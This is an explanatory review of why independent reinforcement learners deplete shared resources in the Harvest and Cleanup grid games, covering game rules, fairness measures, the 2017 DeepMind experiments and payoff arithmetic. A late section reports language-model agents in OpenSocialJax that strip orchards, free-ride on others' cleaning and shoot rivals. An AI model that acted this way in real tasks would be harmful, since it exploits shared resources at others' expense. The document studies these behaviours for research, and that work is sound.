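# Why independent reinforcement learners deplete shared resources, and what inequity aversion changed

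## Shared resources, the two games and the agents that play them

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. When several agents learn in the same world, each for its own reward, they face a problem that economists know from fisheries and pastures. Each agent gains by taking more from a shared resource or leaving its upkeep to others, but the group ends up poorer than it would with some restraint.

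Most of the evidence comes from two small grid games, Harvest and Cleanup. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced Harvest, which they called the commons game, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) added Cleanup in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and gave their agents a dislike of unequal rewards, based on a model of fairness from behavioural economics. Both teams worked at the AI company DeepMind. What the agents do in these games, and whether a sense of fairness helps them, depends a good deal on the rules, including how fast apples regrow.

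### Stock, flow and upkeep

It is hard to keep people out of a common-pool resource, and the resource shrinks when anyone takes from it. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are the usual examples. Perolat and colleagues describe renewable ones in terms of a stock and a flow. In a fishery, the stock is the fish in the water and the flow is the new fish added each season. Users can live off the flow indefinitely, but its size depends on the stock, so anyone who takes more than the flow reduces everyone's future catch. That person keeps all of the extra fish but bears only a share of the loss.

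Users can ruin such a resource in two ways. They may take too much, which economists call a problem of appropriation, or fail to maintain it, which is a problem of provision. An irrigation canal, for example, silts up without maintenance even if no farmer draws more than a fair share of water. Such maintenance is a public good, something that individuals work to provide and everyone can use. Harvest isolates the problem of appropriation, which requires users to hold back, and Cleanup isolates the problem of provision, which requires someone to do unpaid work.

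*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gives the best-known version of the pessimistic argument. A herdsman who adds an animal to an open pasture gains nearly +1 and loses only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the effects of overgrazing. So they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The same reasoning applies to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking it out. Fieldwork has shown that the argument does not hold in general. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues gathered cases of fishers and farmers who had managed shared resources for long periods under their own rules. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a place and how. Hardin later restricted his prediction to an "unmanaged" commons in an article on Econlib. Ostrom's group did find that the prediction holds fairly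 well among strangers who cannot communicate, and so cannot form agreements or norms, which is close to the situation of the learning agents described below.

Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, studied the problem in a laboratory commons whose resources change over space and time. According to Perolat and colleagues, participants in experiments of this type move a figure around a screen in real time and earn money for each unit they collect. Janssen's participants could also pay a fee to fine one another. Harvest is modelled on this work, with learning programs in place of the participants.

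### The agents

Harvest and Cleanup are both partially observable Markov games. Such a game has a set of states; in a grid game, a state records where every agent, apple and piece of waste is. At each step, agent i receives an observation that usually shows only part of the state, such as a window of squares around it, and picks an action. The current state and everyone's actions together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent collects its own reward. An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, or more exactly into probabilities of actions. Its aim is to maximise its expected discounted return,

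Vᵢ = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are agent i's rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default. At that rate a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, in episodes that last 1,000 steps.

An independent learner pursues this aim using only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It has no team reward and exchanges no messages. This is simple to set up, but it violates the algorithms' assumption that the environment's behaviour stays fixed, because the other agents are learning too.

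Three algorithms recur in research on these games. Perolat and colleagues used DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Hughes and colleagues used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy alongside a predictor of returns and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than predicted. Many copies of the agent play in parallel. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also compares results with predictions, but limits how far one update can move the policy. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, describe PPO as widely used in recent work on these games.

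Agents described as "independent" sometimes share a policy network. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast reimplementation of nine such games, the main PPO curves come from agents that share a single network. The paper also reports nearly identical learning curves for agents trained with separate networks.

### What makes a game a social dilemma

The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

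A grid game has no button marked "cooperate". Cooperation there is a long run of moves, such as walking past the last apple in a patch, and an agent has to learn how to carry it out as well as whether to. A sequential social dilemma keeps the incentive structure and drops the buttons. Hughes and colleagues define it for N players as a Markov game plus two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Write C(k) for the average payoff of a player who cooperates when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for the payoff of a player who defects in the same company. The game and the two sets of policies form a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

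1. C(N−1) > D(0): everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect.
2. C(N−1) > C(0): cooperating among cooperators beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small, which is called fear, or when k is large, which is called greed, or both.

An agent may defect out of fear, because the others are defecting and would exploit it if it cooperated, or out of greed, because the others are cooperating and it can exploit them. The prisoner's dilemma above has both motives, since defecting yields 1 rather than 0 against a defector and 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator. Stag Hunt, in which two hunters bring down a stag only if neither leaves to chase easier prey, has only fear. Chicken, in which two drivers each hope the other will swerve, has only greed.

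(The original notation needs a little care. Hughes and colleagues print the second condition as R_c(N) > R_c(0), having defined R_c(ℓ) as the average payoff of the cooperators when there are ℓ of them. With no cooperators there is nothing to average, so R_c(0) must mean the payoff of a lone cooperator, and their two-player examples use it that way.)

They call a dilemma *intertemporal* if a defecting policy also earns the most reward over the next few steps, whatever the other agents are doing. Both games fit this definition because collecting an apple gives a reward at once, while the damage from a stripped patch or a filthy river builds up later.

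A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C(k) and D(k) against k, the number of others who cooperate. The higher curve at each value of k shows the better choice for one more player. If the defection curve is higher everywhere, the only stable outcome is at the left edge, where everyone defects. If the cooperation curve is higher at the right edge, universal cooperation is stable once reached. Many diagrams add a dotted line for the average payoff of the whole group, and the difference between its peak and its value at the stable outcome shows how much the group loses.

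Researchers can't derive these curves by hand for a grid game, so they train policies of each kind and measure what they earn. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues forced cooperation by blocking some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. For Cleanup, they forced free-riding by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. Guo and colleagues instead took cooperators from groups trained on a common reward and defectors from groups trained on individual rewards, and averaged the results over 30 episodes. Their payoffs show fear in the open-map version of Harvest, where a single defector can hurt everyone badly by taking the last apple of a patch. In Cleanup the payoffs show greed, because at least three agents must clean before apples grow, and once enough of them do, an agent earns more by staying in the orchard.

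The Harvest result is milder than Hardin's argument. His herdsman gains from adding another animal whatever the others do, whereas an agent in this diagram earns more by cooperating if all the others cooperate. But the diagram compares only two kinds of policy. An agent that took slightly more than its share and always left the last apple would appear on neither curve, and might well do better than both. A Schelling diagram can establish that a game is a dilemma for the trained policies, which is all the definition requires, but it cannot rule out that an agent would gain by switching to some other policy.

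### Harvest

Agents walk around a grid and collect apples, each worth 1. At every step, an empty apple square regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. If none remain, the probability is zero, so a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends, normally after 1,000 steps, and the map resets. The apples on the map are the stock and the regrowth is the flow. Hughes and colleagues point out that the patches on their starting map are precariously linked, so a sustainable policy has to favour the dense areas and spare the apples that connect patches. In the version Wu and Silva use, apples also cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing.

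The regrowth probabilities differ from paper to paper:

| Apples nearby | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Compared with the 2017 rule, the 2018 rule halves the regrowth rate next to a single apple, doubles it next to two, and gives no bonus for a very dense patch. *SocialJax* is slower throughout. A square with one neighbouring apple regrows after 100 steps on average under the 2017 rule, 200 under the 2018 rule and 1,000 in *SocialJax*, the length of a whole episode. A nearly stripped patch can therefore recover under the 2017 rule but is effectively lost in *SocialJax*.

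Group size, map and how far agents can see also vary. Perolat and colleagues used groups of twelve agents, each seeing 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Hughes and colleagues used five agents with a 15-by-15 window. *SocialJax* has seven agents with an 11-by-11 window, and two extra maps with rooms that agents can defend at the door. Mohamed and colleagues put seven agents on a 16-by-38 map and let them see all of it in the main experiments.

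Gathering is a similar game that is easy to confuse with Harvest. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, Gathering's apples return on a fixed 25-step timer no matter how many the agents have eaten. Agents can fight over these apples but cannot deplete them, so we can learn little about over-harvesting from Gathering.

### The two beams

In both games agents can also act against each other, and here the 2017 and 2018 papers part ways more seriously than over regrowth.

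The time-out beam of Perolat and colleagues removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. It doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses the chance to collect apples and the user spends time chasing and aiming. The fining beam of Hughes and colleagues leaves the target where it is but takes 50 points from it and 1 from the user, who loses nothing for a miss. This is closer to Janssen's human experiments, in which participants paid to fine each other. Perolat and colleagues had deliberately departed from that design, arguing that a time-out is more realistic because it affects the game itself and not just the scores.

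Whether a hit causes a time-out or a fine affects how to interpret a result. A time-out takes a harvester off the map, so a group that fights a lot also harvests its apples more slowly, whether or not any agent has learned restraint. A fine leaves everyone on the map, so it can protect the apples only by changing what agents do. Each fine also removes 51 points from the group's total, so a group that eats 500 apples and lands ten hits finishes at −10. Two papers that both report a collective return for "Harvest" may therefore be measuring quite different things.

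Both beams remain in use. Wu and Silva keep the time-out beam. Mohamed and colleagues use the fining beam in their version of Harvest, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a punishing action with the same reward penalties.

### Cleanup

In Cleanup, agents collect apples from an orchard, each worth a reward of 1. Waste collects in a river some way off, and the more waste there is, the fewer apples grow. At each step a new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 per cent of the river. At that saturation point, apples stop growing. In the 2018 version an episode starts just past saturation, so no agent gets any reward until one of them cleans. Agents clean with a short-range beam, so they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no reward. To keep the amount of waste steady, the group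 has to remove one piece every two steps on average.

The orchard in Cleanup is still a common-pool resource in the sense that an apple one agent eats is gone for the others, but eating does not slow regrowth. An agent harms the group by staying away from the river, which is why Hughes and colleagues class the game as a public goods dilemma.

Anyone who rebuilds the game from the published formulas may get the growth rule backwards. The main text of the 2018 paper says that growth falls linearly as waste rises. But its appendix gives the growth probability as 0.125x, where x is the saturation of the river, so apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. Presumably x should measure how far the river is from saturation. *SocialJax* has a similar error in its growth probability, which is a maximum rate multiplied by (f − θ_d)/(θ_r − θ_d), with the fraction held between 0 and 1, where f is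 the polluted share of the river. Guo and colleagues label θ_d the lower end of the pollution range and θ_r the upper end, so growth rises with pollution. Swapping the two labels gives the intended rule.

Later versions change the price or the difficulty of cleaning:

- In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* each use of the cleaning beam costs 1 point, so a cleaner loses reward as well as time.
- One setting in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* makes the beam fail half the time.
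- In *OpenSocialJax* (2026) agents have to combine tools and find out by experiment which combinations remove waste, on maps that a program generates.
- *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) plays Cleanup with ten agents, twice as many as the 2018 paper.

### Measuring what a group achieves

In a single-agent game, the return measures how well learning is going. With several agents, it can fail to show a collapse or a monopoly, so Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures of how a group is doing. For an episode of T steps with N agents, let Rᵢ be the total reward of agent i.

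**Collective return** is the total reward of the group, U = Σᵢ Rᵢ. The 2017 and 2018 papers divide U by T to get the reward per step, while Mohamed and colleagues report the sum.

**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard measure of inequality, which compares every pair of agents:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect rewards, S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the mean step at which agent i receives a positive reward.

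**Peace** is the average number of agents in play, P = (NT − time-out steps)/T, where the time-out steps are summed over all agents.

In a ten-step episode with two agents, agent A eats an apple at steps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Agent B eats at steps 5 and 7 and spends the last three steps in time-out. The collective return is 8, or 0.8 per step. The agents' returns differ by 4 in each of the two ordered pairs, so equality is E = 1 − 8/(2 × 2 × 8) = 0.75. A's mean eating time is 4 and B's is 6, so sustainability is S = 5. Peace is (20 − 3)/10 = 1.7, out of a possible 2.

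Each measure has limitations. Equality (E) never reaches zero when all returns are non-negative. If one agent takes everything, E equals 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.2 for five. Fines can make returns negative, and the formula then stops making sense. Two agents with returns of 10 and −6 have an equality of −1. Sustainability gives every agent the same weight, however little it ate; averaging over apples instead would give 4.5 in the sustainability example. In a 1,000-step game of Harvest, steady eating gives a sustainability value near 500, and a much lower value means the agents stripped the map early. A high value does not necessarily mean success, since a group that ate only a handful of apples late in the episode would also score well. Peace applies only to the time-out beam, because fines don't remove agents from play.

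For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues also count the waste cells that agents clean, as a direct measure of contribution. Mohamed and colleagues add the return of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare, which in these two games is the geometric mean of the values 1 + Rᵢ, minus 1, with negative returns counted as zero. If agents A and B collect 4 apples each, Nash welfare is 4. It falls to about 3.6 if A collects 6 and B collects 2, and to 2 if A collects all 8, although the collective return is 8 in each case.

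## What independent learners do to a shared resource

Groups of independent learners usually deplete the shared resource in Harvest. In the most fully documented experiment, which Perolat and colleagues ran in 2017, the group recovered only after its members had learned to knock one another out of the game. The experiment built on a method that three of the team had published with other DeepMind researchers earlier that year.

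### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of independent DQN learners in a grid world and used the learned policies to classify the game. They sorted the policies by a measurable behavior, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Policies from settings that produced little aggression counted as cooperative, and those from settings that produced a lot counted as defecting. Playing the two kinds against each other gave four average payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The grid game is a sequential social dilemma if an ordinary payoff table with these values would be a social dilemma. The two-player test also requires 2R > T + S, which ensures that two players can't do just as well by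 taking turns exploiting each other. The later N-player definition drops this condition.

In Gathering, two agents compete for apples, and either can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to return and how long a removed agent stayed out. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removals long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals short. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent paired with an aggressive one never had the apples to itself.

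In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. Each wolf near the capture gets a reward, which is larger when both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Agents with bigger neural networks shot more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both effects to how hard the behaviors are to learn, since hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more in Gathering, probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later.

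Harvest kept the beam and the DQN learners, but its apples, unlike Gathering's, could run out for good.

### One learner alone

Perolat and colleagues gave each agent its own small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for each of eight actions: four steps, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. Each agent started out acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to 10 per cent.

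The first experiment used a single agent. Such an agent can deplete its own supply of apples, but it has no reason to, since it alone collects whatever it leaves to regrow. The map was small, and an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple on it, so the agent had to learn to avoid this. Its returns rose steadily, and by the end its route was close to the best possible. A DQN of this size can therefore learn to harvest sustainably, so the collapse of the group needs another explanation.

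### Twelve learners together

The main experiment used a much larger open map. One agent can't strip this map alone, but several harvesting at once easily can. Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. At the start, the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they walked into, but the group still collected almost as much as it ever would. The agents then learned to head for the dense patches and to avoid using the beam, which brought them no benefit. There was little sign of trouble in the collective return during this phase, but sustainability was already falling because the agents were eating their apples earlier and earlier in the episode.

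By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at finding apples that regrowth could not keep up, and the stock collapsed. At the worst point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the episode, roughly halfway through. The group was now collecting less than half as many apples as it had when the agents acted at random.

The early abundance probably came partly from accidental time-outs, as well as from clumsy harvesting. An agent that picks at random among eight actions fires its beam on about one step in eight, or up to about 125 times in an episode, and any agent it hits sits out 25 steps. Peace, the average number of agents in play, rose during the first phase as agents fired less often.

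Recovery started around episode 1,500. Once apples were scarce, removing a rival benefited the shooter, who could take the apples the rival would have eaten. The agents first learned to fire when almost no apples were left, and then when apples were increasingly plentiful. As peace steadily fell, collective return and sustainability rose until they were slightly above their levels from before the collapse. In a recording of the agents after 3,900 episodes, the apples last until the end.

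### Why the apples came back

The fighting left fewer agents harvesting at any moment. For example, 120 hits in a 1,000-step episode would keep an average of three of the twelve agents out of play. The remaining agents can eat as greedily as before without outpacing regrowth. Perolat and colleagues say the group shrank its effective population below what the map could support. Wu and Silva also attribute the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint.

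A run without the beam supports this account. Unable to remove one another, the agents did not find another solution. They ended training with considerably lower sustainability than the agents that could shoot, and they frequently ran out of apples before the end of an episode.

This comparison can't establish how the beam helped, though. The hits may have removed competitors, or they may have worked as punishment, teaching agents that strip a patch to spare the next one. Removal fits the evidence better, because peace kept falling while the apples recovered, and the agents went on shooting one another even when there was plenty to eat. Under punishment, the shooting should have tailed off, since agents that had learned to spare patches would rarely need to be shot. Some agents may also have learned a little restraint. The sustainability measure can't rule this out because it rises whether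 agents hold back or are absent.

The agents could remove one another without penalty from the start, and after thousands of episodes of doing so, they collected only slightly more than they had at first. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons, which is a generous reading of this result.

### Territory

An agent that can keep others away from a patch is in much the same position as one that lives alone, because the apples it spares will still be there for it later. To see whether a learner would discover this, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave only one of the twelve agents a beam. That agent took over part of the map and drove the others out. It moved around a smaller area than they did but collected more apples, and the stock inside its territory generally stayed healthy. The other eleven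 agents had most of the map and depleted the apples there.

An independent learner can therefore show restraint when other agents are present, at least over apples that nobody else can reach. Perolat and colleagues compare this to real fisheries, where territories have also emerged, and to laboratory games in which human participants often cooperated by dividing the area among themselves. In the simulation, however, one agent prospered while the other eleven shared a depleted area.

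In the next experiment all twelve agents could fire again, and walls made some places easier to defend. There were four maps:

- one with walled regions that each had a single entrance
- one with the same walls, but with the apples closer together in one region, so that they regrew faster there
- one with two extra entrances to each region
- one with no interior walls

Returns were more unequal on the maps where agents could more easily shut others out. With single entrances and equal regions, the first agent to learn to guard a region took the largest share for a long time, but its advantage eventually faded. When one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. On the maps with extra entrances or no walls, an early lead made no lasting difference. Exclusion can preserve apples, but where it works well, who gets to eat them may depend on little more than which agent learned to guard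 a region first.

### What an agent gains by shooting

Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram to compare policies that use the beam with policies that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by shooting than by not shooting, however many of the others shot. The only equilibrium is therefore for all twelve to shoot, but the group's average return is highest when five agents shoot and seven never do.

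The best mixture includes some shooters because a completely peaceful group has no way to reduce its own numbers, while a group of only shooters presumably loses too much time to aiming and time-outs. Neither kind of policy involves deliberate restraint, so the diagram leaves out a group whose members all hold back, which might do better than any mixture on the curve.

Training also changed how one agent's choice affected the others. After 500 episodes, an agent that switched from shooting to not shooting lowered the returns of all the others. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were already peaceful, the same switch helped the remaining shooters and hurt the peaceful agents. This is probably because the shooters had one fewer opponent, while the peaceful agents had one more competitor for unguarded apples.

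### Other algorithms and another resource

The collapse also occurs with algorithms other than DQN. Mohamed and colleagues count the A3C agents that Hughes and colleagues trained in 2018 among the independent learners that fail to cooperate, and the independent actor-critic agents in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* left hardly any apples on the map by the end of an episode. Mohamed and colleagues' own PPO agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average, whereas steady harvesting would put that average near 500. The beam in their experiment imposed fines and removed nobody, so the agents could not have recovered the way the 2017 group did. The PPO agents' scores were low and almost equal, with the average agent finishing on about 30 points and the worst-off on 28. In Cleanup, where the harm comes from neglect, the same kind of agent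 rarely cleaned the river.

There is less recent evidence on Q-learning without a deep network. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, found that independent Q-learners defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that game has no resource to deplete. Q-learning agents in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* do badly in Cleanup, but they share a single table of values and receive part of the group's average reward, so they aren't independent learners.

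Independent learners fail only at some levels of scarcity. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) simulated a water treatment plant that supplies four agents. At each step, each agent opens or shuts its valve, and the plant gains a fixed amount of water. With all four valves open, the agents draw a total of 0.1 units per step. Unlike in Harvest, a low stock doesn't slow the inflow, but drawing too much can still empty the plant, which ends the episode. Every valve can stay open when the inflow is 0.1, but when it is 0.03 the agents have to keep their valves shut about 70 per cent of the time to make the water last.

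The independent learners in this study used A2C, a close relative of A3C. They showed little restraint when water was plentiful, which was harmless. But when the inflow dropped from 0.042 to 0.03, the lowest level tested, their restraint fell markedly, even though they needed more of it. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that restraint is difficult for the agents to learn under extreme scarcity.

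Pretorius and colleagues' Schelling diagram for an inflow of 0.055 is more encouraging. It has one equilibrium with two cooperators and two defectors, and another in which all four agents cooperate and the group earns the most it can. They consider both equilibria fragile, since the group might not return to either after a disturbance. The policies in the diagram also came from training at different inflows. The diagram therefore shows that agents have a reason to keep cooperating once they all do, but it doesn't show whether a group learning together at that inflow would reach full cooperation.

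### Language models in the same dilemmas

Unlike a DQN that starts from random moves, large language models can read the rules of these games, reason about the other players and write down a plan. In October 2026, *OpenSocialJax* tested eight of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with partly hidden rules. Playing doesn't change the model itself, so these agents are not independent reinforcement learners. They adapt through a record of what they have discovered and through notes that they carry from one trial to the next. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which could not communicate, and played five trials of up to 400 steps on each of three maps. The instructions told each agent that only its own score counted and, in Harvest, that a patch eaten bare never grows back.

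No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. Most of the models stripped theirs early every time and scored only a little better than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for the next best model. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial and then began to die sooner. From the third trial on, nearly all of its agents had noted that holding back didn't benefit them because the others would strip the patches anyway. When one Claude agent played alongside four other models, it stopped holding back, and the orchard disappeared as fast as it did in those models' own teams. The agents could also shoot each other, and a hit made the target lose 12 steps, but one Claude agent noted that shooting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

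In the Cleanup version, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in almost every team. This can be a sensible division of labour, and the teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 kept both their cleaning and their returns high. Four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In the mixed team, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team did well overall, but the Claude agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself. The agents' notes suggest how the free-riding began. When an agent saw others cleaning the river, it concluded that the apples would keep growing without its help. It could see only the apples it had eaten itself, so, according to the researchers, it credited a good trial to its own harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that had made the apples grow.

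## Why learning leads to depletion

Groups of learners can deplete a resource for two reasons. First, taking more may be each agent's best response to what the others are doing, so even a perfect learner would do it. Second, restraint may earn each agent more reward, but the agents never discover this because the benefits come late and depend on luck and on what everyone else is learning. Changing the rewards helps with the first problem, while the second requires a better learning method.

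Incentives and the difficulties of learning both seem to contribute to the collapse in Harvest and Cleanup. Researchers have measured the incentives by training agents to cooperate or defect and comparing what they earn, so that part of the explanation is well established. The difficulties of learning are also real, but how much each one contributes is largely inferred, because most of the experiments change the incentives and the learning problem together.

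### The last apple

Suppose that a patch in Harvest is down to one apple, with four empty squares in range of it. Under the 2018 rule, each empty square regrows its apple with probability 0.005 per step as long as the last apple stands, so the patch produces 0.02 apples per step on average. An agent that eats the last apple gets 1 at once and nothing more from the patch. If it leaves that apple and eats each new one as it appears, its expected return at a discount factor of 0.99 is

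0.02 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.02 × 99 = 1.98.

(The sum ignores the end of the episode, but this makes little difference if the end is several hundred steps away.) An agent that has the patch to itself should therefore leave the apple. It loses 1 per cent of the apple's value by waiting one step, but the patch produces 2 per cent of an apple in that step.

If five agents share the new apples equally, leaving the last apple is worth 1.98/5, or about 0.40, to each of them, while eating it is still worth 1. The agent that eats it gains 0.60 and the other four lose 0.40 each, so the group loses 0.98. Even with only two agents, each would gain more by eating the apple, since a half share is worth 0.99. Perolat and colleagues give the general condition from economic theory, which is that users keep taking from a commons as long as each one's share of the marginal social cost is smaller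 than the gain from one more unit. An agent that understood this problem could not solve it by holding back alone.

Rivals also create a risk that the apple won't be there later. If the others take it with probability 0.05 per step, each future reward counts only if the apple has survived until then. The effective discount factor drops to 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, and leaving the apple is worth

0.02 × 0.9405/(1 − 0.9405) ≈ 0.32,

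even to an agent that somehow keeps every new apple for itself. A risk of just 1 per cent per step is enough to make eating the better choice. The shared patch illustrates greed, because eating pays although the others hold back, and the risky one illustrates fear.

Restraint can be worth more than 1.98, since an owner could also leave the first new apples unpicked. If all five squares are in range of one another, the patch is most productive when it has three apples, yielding 0.1 apples per step. Allowing for the wait, this plan is worth about 5.6 to a sole owner and 1.1 to each of five agents who share the patch, slightly more than eating the last apple. But the plan is hard to keep to, because once there are three apples, an agent that takes them all gets nearly 3, while its share of the continuing harvest is worth only about 2.

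The answer also depends on the discount factor and the regrowth rate, which researchers choose. At a discount factor of 0.9, leaving the last apple is worth 0.18 to a sole owner. With the slower regrowth in *SocialJax* and a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 0.40. Both values are below the reward for eating the apple, so a lone agent that had learned perfectly would still strip the patch. Yet researchers score the group on undiscounted rewards, and over 1,000 steps the patch in the 2018 version yields 20 apples, or 4 for each of five agents. Some of what looks like a failure to cooperate may therefore result from agents discounting future rewards.

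Faster regrowth can remove the conflict altogether. If empty squares regrew about two and a half times as fast, five agents with a discount factor of 0.99 would each do better by leaving the last apple, provided the others did too. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* describes an economic model with a similar threshold. In equilibrium, users preserve the resource indefinitely above a certain regrowth rate and deplete it at lower rates. In the paper's tests of the model with people, groups needed both favourable regrowth and enough members willing to follow a rule that required personal sacrifice to sustain the resource.

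### How far patience helps

In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) analysed how patience affects cooperation in a public goods game where a lack of cooperation can cause a collapse that hurts everyone. When the collapse is severe enough and far enough away, more concern for the future turns the tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, where cooperating is each player's best choice if the others cooperate too. It can also produce a "comedy of the commons", where cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. Under other conditions, strong concern for the future makes no such difference. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the analysis also included actors that learn by an actor-critic method, the same broad family as A3C and PPO.

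*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example with two agents. Each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a prosperous environment collapses at the next step. After a collapse, both agents take a penalty of 5 at every step until the environment recovers, which happens with probability 0.01 per step. The agents always ended up defecting when the discount factor was below 0.7 and cooperating when it was above 0.85. In between, both outcomes were stable, and which one the agents reached depended on their initial strategies.

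This example separates the two kinds of cause better than most, because its agents follow learning equations that average out all chance events. Below a discount factor of 0.7, the agents defect because their discounted rewards favour it, not because of bad luck or too little data. Between 0.7 and 0.85, however, a pair that ends up defecting has missed a cooperative outcome that would have lasted. The outcome in this range also depends on history. When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83, but when the researchers lowered it again, cooperation survived until about 0.7.

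The thresholds don't transfer to Harvest, where groups collapse at a discount factor of 0.99. More agents share the resource in Harvest, and a stripped patch yields no more apples but carries no further penalty. The last apple still follows the same pattern. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 1,000 steps to go, leaving it is worth about 2.5 to each of five agents if they all hold back. If rivals take it with probability 0.05 per step, leaving it is worth only 0.37, again assuming the agent gets every new apple. Patient agents therefore have no incentive to take the apple when the others leave it (greed), but they still have one when the others are likely to take it (fear). This makes the situation a coordination game, in which the agents still have to reach the better outcome.

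The speed of the damage also affects whether agents cooperate. The Harvard Gazette's *Studying games to understand the evolution of cooperation* (2018) reports on a theory, developed by Martin Nowak and others, of games in which players' choices change the environment. Players have a strong incentive to keep cooperating if the environment deteriorates sharply after a defection, but slow deterioration makes cooperation harder. Harvest has some slow and some sharp deterioration. Under the 2018 rule, an empty square with three apples nearby regrows as fast as one with six, so the first agents to thin out a dense patch do no visible harm. The sharp loss comes only when the last apple is taken, and by then an agent that holds back depends on everyone else within reach doing the same.

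### Measuring the incentives

The last-apple calculation covers only one patch. To analyze a whole game, researchers use the payoffs that trained policies earn. Leibo and colleagues put these in a table for two players, but a table becomes awkward for larger groups because five players with two policies each have 32 possible combinations. In a Schelling diagram, researchers treat the players as interchangeable and count only how many cooperate. This leaves ten average payoffs for five players, five for cooperating and five for defecting.

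Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or free-ride by restricting what they could do, so their diagrams show what cooperation earns when agents don't have to discover it. Wherever the defection curve is higher, better learning would not help, because an agent that understood the game perfectly would still choose the defecting policy over the cooperating one. Both games met the definition of a social dilemma under this test, which is the best evidence that incentives, and not just poor learning, hinder cooperation.

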